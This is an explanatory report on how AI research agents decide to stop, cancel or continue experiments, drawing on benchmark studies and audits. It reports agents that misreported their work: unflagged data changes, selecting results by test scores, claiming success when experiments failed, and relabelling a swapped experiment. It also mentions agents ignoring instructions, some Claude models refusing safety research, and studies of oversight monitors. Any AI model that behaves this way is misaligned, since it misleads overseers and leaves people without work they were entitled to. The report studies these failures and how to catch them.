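Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran a similar test in *TasteVal* on 1,173 experiments from longer projects, and also showed the models the earlier experiments and their scores. They divided each error by how much scores had typically moved from one experiment to the next in that project. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608. Because identical runs vary randomly, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of about 0.211. Models closed roughly half the gap between these two errors. This test also measured score prediction, and Jaffe and Sherburn didn't ask people to make the same predictions.

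### Choosing experiments as well as an expert

TasteVal's main test compares how well models and people run a whole project, rather than how well they make single predictions. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience, and at least two of them attempted each of the eight machine-learning tasks. The expert or model chose the experiments, and the same coding agent ran them in every attempt. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one processor.

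The baseline was the best expert attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable score, but the uncertainty is large (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5's final scores were only about 14% better than the experts'.

This doesn't isolate score prediction or flaw detection, because an agent can find a good solution quickly by proposing sensible experiments, without being able to pick out a bad one. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A single run can't distinguish a small improvement from luck, so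 a capable model often overlooked a basic design flaw.

The experts also cancelled more experiments, averaging 5.38 out of about 49 proposed in their best attempts, compared with 1.55 out of about 24 for Opus 5.5. This difference doesn't show who judged better, because experts usually tested one change at a time, while Fable 5.1, for example, put several training runs into each experiment and so had less reason to cancel all of it.

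TasteVal also checks designs before they are run. Claude Opus 4.8 reads each description and can reject it for several reasons, including being too vague to carry out without further research decisions. In an early trial on 30 designs, its decisions matched Jaffe and Sherburn's every time, but with so few cases the true error rate could be as high as about 10%. An experiment can also be fully described and still be badly flawed. The description of the duplicates experiment, for example, specifies the texts, the number of runs and the quiz, so it would probably pass.

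### Running the experiments a model is unsure about

A wrong forecast does less damage if the model gives it low confidence. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the records of almost 500,000 machine-learning programs. Given a program's code and a description of the data, the model predicts what the program will print, including its score or the error message if it crashes.

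On 1,700 programs it hadn't seen, the model's predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, against 41.1% for the best general-purpose model tested. It predicted the score to within 5% in 78.1% of cases. Copying the score of the most similar training program was that accurate in 55.6% of cases, so part of the model's success came from the new programs' similarity to its training data. The new programs also came from the same 17 tasks as the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would predict experiments on a new research question.

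The model's confidence is the probability it gives to its most likely outcome, whether that is a clean run or a particular type of error. If confidence falls below a set threshold, the agent runs the program. Otherwise it accepts the prediction without running it. This rule makes the agent run an experiment when it is unsure of the outcome, whereas a cautious agent with a veto might cancel it.

Ko and colleagues use separate thresholds for predicted successes and predicted failures. A program that crashes usually does so within seconds, so checking a predicted failure takes little time, while a successful program may train for hours. The agent always runs a program that the model predicts will beat the best score so far. Agents that used the predictions to choose among several candidate programs performed up to 22.1% better on average than the same agent without them, and spent less time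 on real runs.

Under one rule, a program never runs if the model predicts that it will exceed its time limit. This avoids the failures that would take the most time, but it leaves no way to check during the search which of those predictions were wrong.

Predicting a crash is closer to finding a flaw than predicting a score is, because a crash leaves the experiment's question unanswered. But many flawed experiments run without an error. MLE-World could correctly predict, with full confidence, that the duplicates experiment would finish without an error and still miss its flaw.

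### Knowing when not to act

An agent may notice a problem and carry on anyway. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. Each pair has one task the agent should carry out and an almost identical one it should decline or ask about. In one example, the agent has to confirm that a document is the approved 2024 version before summarising it. In the altered task, the document's own record gives 2024 but the official register gives 2025.

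The altered tasks contain eight kinds of problem. An agent can notice five of them before starting: missing details, an ambiguous request, conflicting requirements, high stakes, and a lack of suitable tools. The other three appear only once the work has begun: a tool failure, conflicting evidence, and a new risk.

An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets both right with probability p·(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at refusing when they should. The test included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced.

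Some agents recognised the problem only after they had acted. When a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and book another, the agent cancelled first, then found no suitable seat and reported that the rebooking had failed. A research agent that made the same mistake might use up a rare sample before recognising that it shouldn't have started the experiment.

AgentAbstain is closer to flaw detection than the forecasting studies are, because the agent has to notice that it shouldn't carry out a task as given. But the tasks are general ones, such as managing files and bookings, and each has one planted problem. Spotting a flaw in a research design may require knowledge of the field, and several weak doubts may matter more than any single contradiction. Liu and colleagues also count a request for clarification as correct, so a high score would show that an agent knows when to pause work, which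 is less than it needs to decide well whether to cancel an experiment.

### When greater accuracy makes decisions worse

Suppose a laboratory has two agents to check its designs, with q = 0.4 and c = 100 as before. The strict agent rejects 70% of flawed designs and 20% of sound ones. The lenient agent rejects 25% of flawed designs and 2% of sound ones.

| Agent | Designs it judges correctly | Gain at V = 250, before the cost of checking | Gain at V = 500, before the cost of checking |
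|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 76% | 10 | −20 |
| Lenient | 69% | 8.2 | 5.2 |

The strict agent is more accurate, but it does worse when sound results are very valuable. Accuracy weights missed flaws and false vetoes equally, although at V = 500 a false veto is four times as bad as a missed flaw.

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, make a similar point about monitors that stop an agent partway through a task and start it again from the beginning. Suppose half of all attempts would succeed if left alone. A monitor stops 90% of the attempts that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed, so it is 90% accurate. A new attempt, with whatever budget remains, succeeds with probability r. Restarting rescues some failures and ruins some successes, so the success rate changes by

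0.5 × 0.9 × r − 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − r) = 0.5r − 0.05

With 90% accuracy, the monitor lowers the success rate by five percentage points if a new attempt can't succeed in the time left, but raises it by 35 points if a new attempt succeeds 80% of the time. The difference comes entirely from what the agent can do after stopping, which accuracy doesn't measure.

That calculation is a worked example, and Jain and Vedam didn't train a monitor. They did examine a simple restart rule in records of coding agents fixing software faults. Each agent was allowed 30 calls to its model, and the rule stopped any attempt that hadn't succeeded after 16 calls and started again. On the first seven tasks, it raised the estimated success rate of GPT-5.6 Luna by 2.29 points. The whole gain came from one failing attempt on one task and didn't recur on 12 new tasks.

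The same rule lowered a DeepSeek model's success rate on the original seven tasks from 68.57% to 26.29%. The DeepSeek model worked more slowly, and many of its successful attempts needed more than 16 calls. The rule therefore stopped attempts that were on course to succeed, and the new attempts had even less time.

Jain and Vedam then asked, for each model and task and at several points in the work, whether restarting was better than continuing. Attempts were still in progress for 103 of these comparisons, and a cautious statistical test couldn't settle any of them. Each model made only five attempts at each task, and often fewer were still running when the decision came. Even if every new attempt failed, the test would need 42 of them for a single comparison to show that the chance of success was below 10%. Few laboratories would repeat an expensive experiment that often just to check whether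 their agent was right to stop it.

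## Do agents give up on experiments too early?

Once an experiment is under way, the agent has to decide how much weight to give a disappointing result. In the most closely documented trials, agents dropped their best ideas after tests too weak to show whether the ideas worked, then spent days on worse ideas. Other agents continued experiments that were already broken. Misjudging results is a different problem from refusing to do safety research, which some Claude models did because they objected to the work itself.

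### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the main question of a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked that paper's authors to grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The Personas paper is about whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The TabPFN paper is about a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The goal is an alarm that sounds when the model's accuracy falls on new data, even if nobody knows the correct answers yet. The alarm also has to use something specific to this type of model.

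Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 for model calls, separate credit for processors, and five days, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six. The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, but the graders clearly rejected both papers.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring ideas | Planned 42 hours, settled on a method after 5 | Continued into the second day, but committed to its main finding 40 hours early |
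| What the agent dropped | The claim that trained traits affect untrained behaviour | Six approaches to the alarm, all within 14 hours |
| What it reported instead | How the traits relate to each other, with no advantage over a rival method | That the model's inner workings give no useful warning signal |
| Model budget spent | Just over a third | About 40% |
| Grade, out of 6 | 2 | 1 |

Both agents gave up their most ambitious target within ten hours, usually after trying it on small, hand-picked or synthetic data. Bad results weren't always the reason for dropping an idea. The Personas agent had planned to compare three methods, but it ignored the other two after the first gave some basic positive results.

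Although the agents had abandoned promising ideas within hours, neither fundamentally changed its approach after those ten hours. A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft as a conference referee would, and it never recommended acceptance. The TabPFN agent's paper got a "Weak Reject" in all ten rounds of review and revision. The agents mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

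### One abandoned hypothesis

The Personas agent had planned to build its paper around the positive claim that giving a model a trait also changes behaviour nobody trained. Answering the research question required at least one test of this claim.

The agent chose five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and trained models on small sets of text that displayed them. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list for that trait. An early test showed no transfer to untrained behaviour, so the agent dropped the claim. It then used more computing time to repeat the negative finding on several sizes of the Qwen model and on Llama 3.

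Repeating a test on more models doesn't help much if the training texts are the weak part. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the paper, thought the weakness was largely in the training texts. He noted that the agent was looking for behaviours that are hard to produce even under good conditions, such as reward hacking, in which a model games its score. The agent's own reviewer had pointed out that nobody would expect training on a harmless tone to cause harmful actions.

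A fair test would first have shown that the setup could produce the untrained behaviour. Otherwise, a null result may only mean that the setup doesn't work. Africa also wanted a principled choice of traits, better-justified training texts, and a comparison model trained on ordinary instructions. A measure that didn't rely on the training texts' vocabulary would have helped too, since a model can pick up cheerful words without becoming more cheerful in any other way.

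The human researchers' own study, *Persona Cartography* (Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2026), found roughly the kind of positive result the agent gave up on. It used the "Big Five" traits from psychology and models from three families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Changing a model's neuroticism affected how much frustration it showed, and changing its agreeableness affected how much it flattered users. Frustration is close to neuroticism, so this is an easier kind of transfer than reward hacking. The researchers also had months and far more computing time than the agent.

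A short calculation shows why one weak test is a poor reason to stop. Suppose a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true. A small test detects a real effect 40% of the time, and reports an effect that isn't there 5% of the time. After a null result, the chance that the hypothesis is true is

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 21%

If the hypothesis was worth testing at 30%, it is probably still worth testing at 21%. A negative result from a test that detects a real effect 90% of the time would have lowered the chance to about 4%, which is a much better reason to move on. The harm also accumulates over a project, because both agents started with their most ambitious idea and moved towards their least interesting ones as they dropped each idea after a single weak test.

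### Right to drop the ideas, wrong to stop looking

The TabPFN agent's individual decisions are harder to fault. It tested several signals from inside the model, such as its attention patterns, and found that none was useful as an alarm. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, wrote that in his experience those signals don't work. So the agent may have been right to drop them, even though its tests were weak.

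The agent's mistake was to conclude that no such signal exists, which Nguyen called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. It still had more than 100 hours before its original deadline, but it used them to support the negative claim instead of looking for a seventh approach.

The setup may be partly to blame. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the agent had to produce a paper and could not abstain. If it could have reported that six approaches had failed and described what it would try next, it might not have needed to claim that the problem was impossible.

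A negative result can be a good outcome if the agent investigates it properly. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper. The only successful attempt began with a failed hypothesis, that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) could be detected by checking whether the model's answers to the same prompt varied in meaning. The method worked badly, so an agent changed the project to investigate why.

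The new plan had seven hypotheses about the failure, and the agents tested the method on two model families and two collections of prompts. They found that well-trained models often refuse in nearly identical words, which leads the method to wrongly classify the prompt as safe. This accounted for 73–97% of the jailbreaks it missed. The paper claimed only that this version of the method was unreliable, and explained why. The TabPFN paper, by contrast, ruled out signals its agent had never tried.

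The comparison isn't entirely fair to the TabPFN agent. Trehan and Chopra picked the jailbreak idea because it looked feasible, and people had to point out meaningless outputs that the agents had missed. The paper appeared at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required the first author to be an AI system and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

### A second model spent too fast

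Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN evaluation with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. The agent had the same amount of time and money, but if it stopped with some of both left, the software sent it a review of its draft and started it again.

This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It tried one hypothesis after another and began larger tests of a candidate only after spending most of the money. That left a few hundred dollars for writing, enough for a couple of drafts. The paper again lacked a new contribution and sufficiently large experiments. The agent did find a real dataset in which conditions had changed, whereas the Opus agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

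The two models made opposite mistakes with money but produced similar papers. This makes it less likely that one company's model or one piece of software caused the failures, but this evidence comes from only one extra run.

### How far to trust the shadow evaluations

Two research questions are too few to show how often agents give up too early. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the evaluation. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for their position in the debate about AI self-improvement. Some of the core team think runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon, and a poor result for the agents fits that view.

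A software fault also forced Kirgis and colleagues to reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the Personas agent's five times. Each time, the agent lost some of its memory, which could have made it lose track of its plan. Kirgis and colleagues doubt the resets mattered much, since the Personas agent had far fewer and failed in the same ways.

More importantly, no person attempted either question in six days on the same budget. A rushed researcher might also have dropped the ambitious ideas first. The evaluations give good evidence that the agents' tests were too weak, but they don't show that people under the same limits would have run better ones.

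### Dropping the idea but keeping the experiment

An agent can abandon an experiment's main idea without cancelling the experiment. In one of Trehan and Chopra's failed attempts, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was supposed to combine a world model, which predicts what will happen next in an environment, with a tree search, which plans by looking ahead through possible sequences of actions. Training the two together was the project's main contribution.

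The planner could handle only one situation at a time, but the training code gave it a whole batch. This caused errors and slowed training so much that after an hour the run had completed less than 1% of its steps. The run also kept hitting the computing service's time limits. Claude Code then replaced the tree search with a standard method that it described as "vastly more efficient".

The batching error was probably fixable, but the slow training may not have been, since researchers Trehan and Chopra consulted had warned that the idea would need a lot of computing power. Claude Code may therefore have had a good reason to stop, but it ran a different experiment under the original name instead. A second agent that checked the results had to point out that the name no longer fitted.

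The replacement experiment couldn't answer the question either. It compared the new method with the one it was meant to beat in a simple game about crossing a frozen lake. Both methods avoided nearly every accident, so the results could not show which was better. The agent gave up the important part of the project too readily and then finished a test that was not worth running.

In another attempt, agents carried on long after they should have stopped. They rebuilt an existing system called Dreamer to compare it with a new version, but the code fed it rewards of zero, so part of the system had nothing to learn from. The rebuilt system performed 95% below established results. The agents still ran the comparison, and an evaluating agent declared it invalid only afterwards.

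In a third case, the model kept returning to an outdated software library, even after repeated failures and after being told to use another. Whenever something unrelated went wrong, it attributed the problem to the new library and switched back.

Four attempts with models from 2025 can't establish how common either mistake is. People also ended most of the failed experiments, so the study provides little evidence of when the agents would have stopped by themselves.

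### A hundred research tasks

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a weakness that could produce both mistakes. The study used 100 research tasks based on published papers from seven scientific fields. Each task describes what scientists knew before the paper and what puzzled them, but leaves out the method and the findings. In 70 of the tasks, the agent has no score to measure its progress toward an answer, so deciding whether to continue is especially hard.

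Eight combinations of model and software attempted every task, producing 800 runs averaging 92 steps each. Experts read complete runs and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. An AI judge then looked for these patterns in all 800 runs, using the code, data and logs as well as the final report.

On 50 runs labelled by three experts, the judge's agreement with the experts was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that saw only the transcript scored 0.53. The difference matters for finding abandoned experiments, because a report may describe a method that the agent never ran.

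Fei and colleagues trace the failures to one weakness. The agents didn't reliably check their work against their findings, revise it when it failed the check, or question whether their approach made sense. Such an agent could accept a null result from a poor test as easily as a comparison with a broken baseline.

Fei and colleagues attribute the weakness to the models, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and software. That is plausible but not settled, because no model ran in more than one program. Six ran in Claude Code, and the other two each ran in different software. Fei and colleagues are also less certain of their labels for failures of depth and adaptability than of their other labels, and these failures are the closest to a decision to give up.

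### Three possible explanations

An agent might give up on an experiment too early because it misjudges the evidence, because it misjudges its time and budget, or to avoid an unwelcome result. These causes would lead to different behaviour, so the logs from the shadow evaluations help to tell them apart.

**Poor judgement** is the best-supported explanation. An agent that can't tell a weak test from a decisive one will drop good ideas however much money it has, and the Opus agents did this with most of their budgets unspent. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, including the one about hand-picked traits, but listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents gave all of these points about equal weight.

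**Poor awareness of time and budget** also played a part. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. One of the agents declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both could check their remaining time and money, and often did, but they used the information badly. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents learn how long work takes from human writing, and don't recognise how much more they can do in an hour than people can.

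Budgeting can't fully explain why the agents' experiments were too small. GPT-5.6 Sol spent too much, and running out of money partly explains its small experiments, but Opus spent too little and still ran small ones. The extra day didn't rescue the Opus papers, although by then both agents had finished drafts and had little time to start again.

**Avoidance of unwelcome results** has the least support. It predicts that agents will skip tests that could undermine their claims, or will hide the results. Instead, the agents dropped attractive claims and reported negative results. The Personas agent compared its method with a rival given the same training budget and published the result, which overturned the paper's main claim. Seven of the coauthors surveyed beforehand had expected selective reporting or similar manipulation. But Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and their exchanges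 with the model and found no significant cheating, even though these agents, like those that cheated on impossible programming tasks, had no permitted way to give up.

Agents showed some signs of wishful thinking, but that makes an agent continue with a bad experiment, so it doesn't explain why agents dropped good ones. Both Opus agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Trehan and Chopra's agents often announced success when an experiment had plainly failed.

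It is harder to rule out that the agents were avoiding difficult work rather than bad news. A modest negative paper may be easier to finish than an ambitious positive one, and some of Kirgis's collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result resembled reward hacking. The logs don't make it easy to tell whether the agents preferred easy work or sincerely believed that the ambitious idea had failed. The collaborators disagree about whether the problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or getting locked into an early conclusion.

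### Why telling agents to persist isn't enough

Kirgis and colleagues tried telling agents to persist. In pilot runs, the agents had settled on an approach too quickly, so for the main runs the researchers barred them from writing the paper in the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the software restarted the agent whenever it stopped early, and the agent ran out of money before it had properly tested its best candidate.

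A general instruction to stop sooner would be no better. The agents might have ended the Dreamer comparison before wasting more time on a broken baseline, but the Personas agent would have had even less reason to build a stronger test of transfer. Agents also don't cancel too many experiments in general. In the TasteVal projects, Opus 5.5 cancelled a smaller share of its experiments than the human experts did.

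The right response to a disappointing result depends on its cause. The Personas agent needed to continue because its test could easily have missed a real effect. The agents working on Dreamer needed to stop and repair the baseline, because no result from that comparison would have meant anything. An instruction that only makes agents more or less willing to quit would improve one of those decisions and worsen the other.

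## How cancelled experiments can bias the findings

People usually combine the results of many experiments rather than rely on one. If the cancelled experiments would have had different results from the rest, the combined result will be wrong even when every reported number is accurate. The type of error depends on why the agent cancelled them.

| Reason for cancelling | What the decision depends on | Effect on the findings |
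|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the design | How the experiment is set up | Fewer results, but no bias in the rest |
| An expected result | The agent's forecast | The record tilts towards what the agent already believes |
| Early data | Part of the result itself | The estimates are too high or too low |

### Flaws in the design

Suppose the agent vetoes the duplicates experiment because one group of models gets less training. Its decision doesn't depend on which group would have scored higher, so the veto reduces the number of results on duplicates without biasing the remaining ones. This is true even if the agent is wrong about the flaw.

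An agent that cancels flawed experiments has to look equally hard for flaws in every design. Suppose 30% of designs have a flaw, and the agent checks every design that could count against its favourite method but only half of the others. It will cancel 30% of the first group and 15% of the second. Every cancelled experiment will have a real flaw, but the remaining results will still be biased towards that method. For the same reason, a flaw that the agent finds only after seeing a disappointing score deserves some suspicion.

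### Results the agent expects

Suppose 30 of 100 untested ideas would work, and an agent correctly predicts the outcome of 80% of the good ideas and 80% of the bad ones. If it runs only the ideas it expects to work, it will run 24 good ones and 14 bad ones. Anyone reading the results will see a success rate of 63%, although only 30% of the original ideas would have worked.

The 14 failures show the agent where it was too hopeful, but nothing corrects its pessimism about the six good ideas it never ran.

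Agents can also bias the findings when they choose what to test. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) asked two open-source research agents to pick four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. One agent, The AI Scientist v2, made 18% of its choices from the easiest group when it couldn't see how well earlier methods had scored, and 47% when it could. Those scores were higher on the easier datasets. The other agent, Agent Laboratory, mostly took the first four datasets on the list, which is a poor way to choose but didn't favour easy datasets because the order was random.

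Agents also get their expectations from published research, which underreports failures. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines the "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate. In its example, the shares are 92% and 36%, so the gap is 56 percentage points.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes a large 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original was wrong. Still, an agent that trusted the published results would see little point in repeating a study, and might cancel the experiment most likely to correct its beliefs.

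### Early data

An agent that has seen some of the data can bias the estimates directly. Researchers often call a result significant if it would arise less than 5% of the time without a real effect. One test of a useless idea therefore gives a false finding 5% of the time. But if an agent tries ten independent variants of the idea and reports the best, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

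The size of the reported gain is also misleading. If none of the ten variants has any effect, the best one will on average appear about 1.5 standard errors better than it is. A standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, so if scores in the duplicates experiment typically fluctuate by half a point, the best variant will seem to gain about 0.8 points.

An agent can make a similar mistake with one experiment by testing the data as they come in and stopping at the first significant result. With five equally spaced tests and no real effect, it will report a false finding about 14% of the time. The rate would be 23% if the tests were independent, but each test reuses the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

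Stricter thresholds can correct for both multiple variants and repeated looks at the data. With ten variants, requiring each to pass at 0.5% brings the overall false-positive rate back to about 5%. With five looks at the same data, a threshold of about 1.6% at each look does the same. But readers need to know how many variants or looks there were, and they can't if an agent abandons nine variants without reporting them.

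Stopping when early results look bad also causes bias, and the direction depends on what happens to the partial data. Suppose a change really improves scores by one point, but each half of an experiment is equally likely to show a gain of three points or a loss of one. The agent stops whenever the first half shows a loss.

The experiments that finish will show an average gain of two points, twice the true effect. If the stopped experiments disappear from the record, that is the figure people will see. Counting each stopped experiment as a full result gives an average of half a point, which is too low. Counting it by the amount of data it collected, half as much as a finished experiment, gives

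(1 × (−1) + 2 × 2) / 3 = 1

which is correct. An agent can therefore stop unpromising runs early without distorting the overall average, as long as it keeps the partial data and whoever combines the results weights them properly.

### Two research agents that favoured high test scores

Luo and colleagues also tested whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 report selectively. Machine-learning researchers usually train a model on one set of data, use a second (the validation set) to choose between versions, and keep a third (the test set) for a final measurement. A researcher who tries several versions on the test set and reports the best makes the same mistake as in the example of the ten variants.

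Both agents produce several candidate studies and use a language model to decide which one to take forward. Luo and colleagues found that the model had access to the test scores during this selection, and designed an experiment to measure how much the scores affected its choice. They invented a task in which a model has to learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, so that the agents couldn't rely on remembered results. From each of 20 projects, they took five candidates that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test sets. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score, and so on, and changed nothing else.

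The selection step would have made about the same choices if it had ignored the test scores. Each agent chose ten times per project, or 200 times in each condition.

| Agent | Candidate, ranked by training and validation scores | Chosen with original test scores | Chosen with reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst | 1% | 10% |
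| The AI Scientist v2 | Best | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst | 0% | 49% |

The test scores clearly influenced both agents, The AI Scientist v2 much more than the other. But the table doesn't show how often their finished papers are misleading. Candidates in a real project rarely have reversed scores, and when all the scores agree, looking at the test set has no effect.

The bias is also larger when the test set is smaller. Suppose five candidates are equally good, with a true accuracy of 75% and independent errors. The top scorer will look, on average, about half a percentage point better than it is on a test set of 10,000 examples, the size Luo and colleagues used, and about 3.6 points better on a test set of 200.

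Some of the agents' papers left out more basic facts. In another part of the study, each agent did 20 runs on data in which 20% or 30% of the test labels were deliberately wrong, so no valid method should have scored much above 80% or 70%. Agent Laboratory used only part of the supplied data in one run and made up a dataset in another, and neither paper mentioned this. The AI Scientist v2 made such changes in five runs, three of which reported a perfect score, and its papers didn't always disclose them. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either agent looked at the test data during training or chose between measures of accuracy to make its results look better.

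According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said the core findings were "worth taking seriously" but that such systems already carry warnings about the need for human oversight. Jeff Clune, a developer of The AI Scientist v2, said they weren't advising people to publish its output as it is. Both systems predate the current generation of models. Newer models may judge candidates better, but any system whose selection step has access to the test scores risks the same error.

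#### What the logs revealed

Someone who reads only the finished paper has little chance of detecting this kind of selection. Luo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 projects, half of which had selected results after seeing the test scores, and asked it to identify those. It was right 53.5% of the time with only the papers, barely better than chance, and 70% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The share of selective projects it caught rose from 32% to 67%, while its false alarm rate hardly changed, from 25% to 27%.

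The study's four problems also included leaked test data and poor choices of dataset or measure. Across all four, accuracy rose from 51% to 74%. That is good evidence for requiring logs, but a weak basis for accusing researchers automatically. If 100 of 1,000 papers were selective, a checker with the same error rates would catch 67 of them and wrongly flag 243 honest ones.

Selective reporting also leaves the reported numbers intact, so repeating the final calculation may not expose it. *Beyond the Text* (2026), an audit of the code behind 96 agent-written papers, found a related problem. It reproduced the reported results for 33 of them, but in eight of those the code didn't support the paper's claims.

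### What 936 agents reported

A study from late 2026 had more favourable results. From 19 August to 12 November, 35 laboratories let 936 agents do research on alphaXiv, where researchers discuss papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed. People set the broad topics and budgets. The agents chose the hypotheses, designed and ran computer experiments, criticised each other's work in 229 chat rooms and published 936 studies.

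According to Times Higher Education, the agents formed groups in which it was common to retract mistaken claims before publication and to "acknowledge negative findings as often as positive ones". One agent immediately posted a correction to its headline result because, it wrote, the error shouldn't "sit unshared". This is quite different from the behaviour Luo and colleagues found, perhaps because the models were newer or because other agents could see the work as it progressed. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

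Equal numbers of positive and negative findings wouldn't rule out selective reporting. If agents ran 100 experiments, of which 20 worked and 80 didn't, a record with 20 of each would be missing 60 failures. To detect the gap, someone would have to know how many experiments the agents started.

According to Times Higher Education, the agents also often overstated their null results when the evaluation used only the text of the paper. Suppose a small version of the duplicates experiment finds a difference of 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.5. The true effect could plausibly be between a loss of 0.8 points and a gain of 1.2. An agent could accurately write that any gain is probably smaller than 1.2 points, but it would be overstating the result if it wrote that removing duplicates makes no difference.

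*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same distinction and recommends labelling an inconclusive result as inconclusive until someone has collected better data. The TabPFN agent overstated its result in this way when it made a sweeping negative claim.

Overstated null results can lead to more cancellations. If one agent reports that removing duplicates doesn't help, other agents will expect the next experiment on duplicates to fail and may veto it. The first result then goes unchallenged, even though everyone involved reported it openly.

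The agents' papers looked better than they were. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how two AI judges rated 202 of them against comparable human papers without knowing who had written which. The agents' papers averaged 9.32 out of 10 for how well the claims matched the evidence, and the human papers averaged 7.23. But Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese report, says that rerunning the code to check reviewers' important criticisms changed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases.

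Those 156 cases already had a serious criticism against them, so the figure doesn't mean half of all the papers were wrong. The study hasn't been peer reviewed, and Soha adds that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened.

### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Medical researchers have dealt with similar problems for decades. A drug trial can last for years, and the company paying for it often has a financial interest in the result.

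The CONVINCE trial compared treatment based on verapamil, a newer drug, with treatment based on older, cheaper drugs in more than 16,000 people with high blood pressure. The sponsor closed it two years early for commercial reasons. The investigators had planned to continue until they had recorded 2,024 heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease, but they had recorded only 729 when the trial closed.

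The two groups had almost identical numbers of these events, 364 and 365. But with so few in total, verapamil could have lowered the risk by 12% or raised it by 18%. The investigators therefore couldn't conclude that the treatments were equally good, even though thousands of people had taken part in the trial.

The sponsor of CONVINCE, citing commercial reasons, stopped the trial before anyone had revealed which patients were taking which drug. The decision therefore made the estimate less precise but didn't bias it, much as when an agent vetoes an experiment because of a design flaw. If the sponsor had stopped the trial after seeing that verapamil was doing badly, and cited the same reasons, the estimate would have been suspect. People can tell these cases apart only if they know what the decision-maker had seen, so a research agent that cancels an experiment should record which results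 it had looked at as well as its reason.

Many large trials have an independent data monitoring committee to keep early results from the people running the trial. These outside experts examine the results for each treatment group at planned times and recommend whether to continue or stop. The investigators and the sponsor normally see only the recommendation.

The committee usually follows a rule, fixed in advance, that requires stronger evidence at earlier looks. Under the widely used O'Brien-Fleming rule for five looks, stopping at the first look requires a result that chance alone would produce about five times in a million. At the last look, a result that chance would produce about 4% of the time is enough. This keeps the overall chance of a false finding at 5%, compared with 14% if every look used the ordinary 5% threshold.

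A laboratory could copy this arrangement fairly easily. In the duplicates experiment, a separate program could read the scores as each pair of runs finished, apply a fixed numerical rule and send the agent only an instruction to continue or stop. Applying the rule wouldn't require good judgement. The agent would still see crashes and error messages, so that it could repair a broken run.

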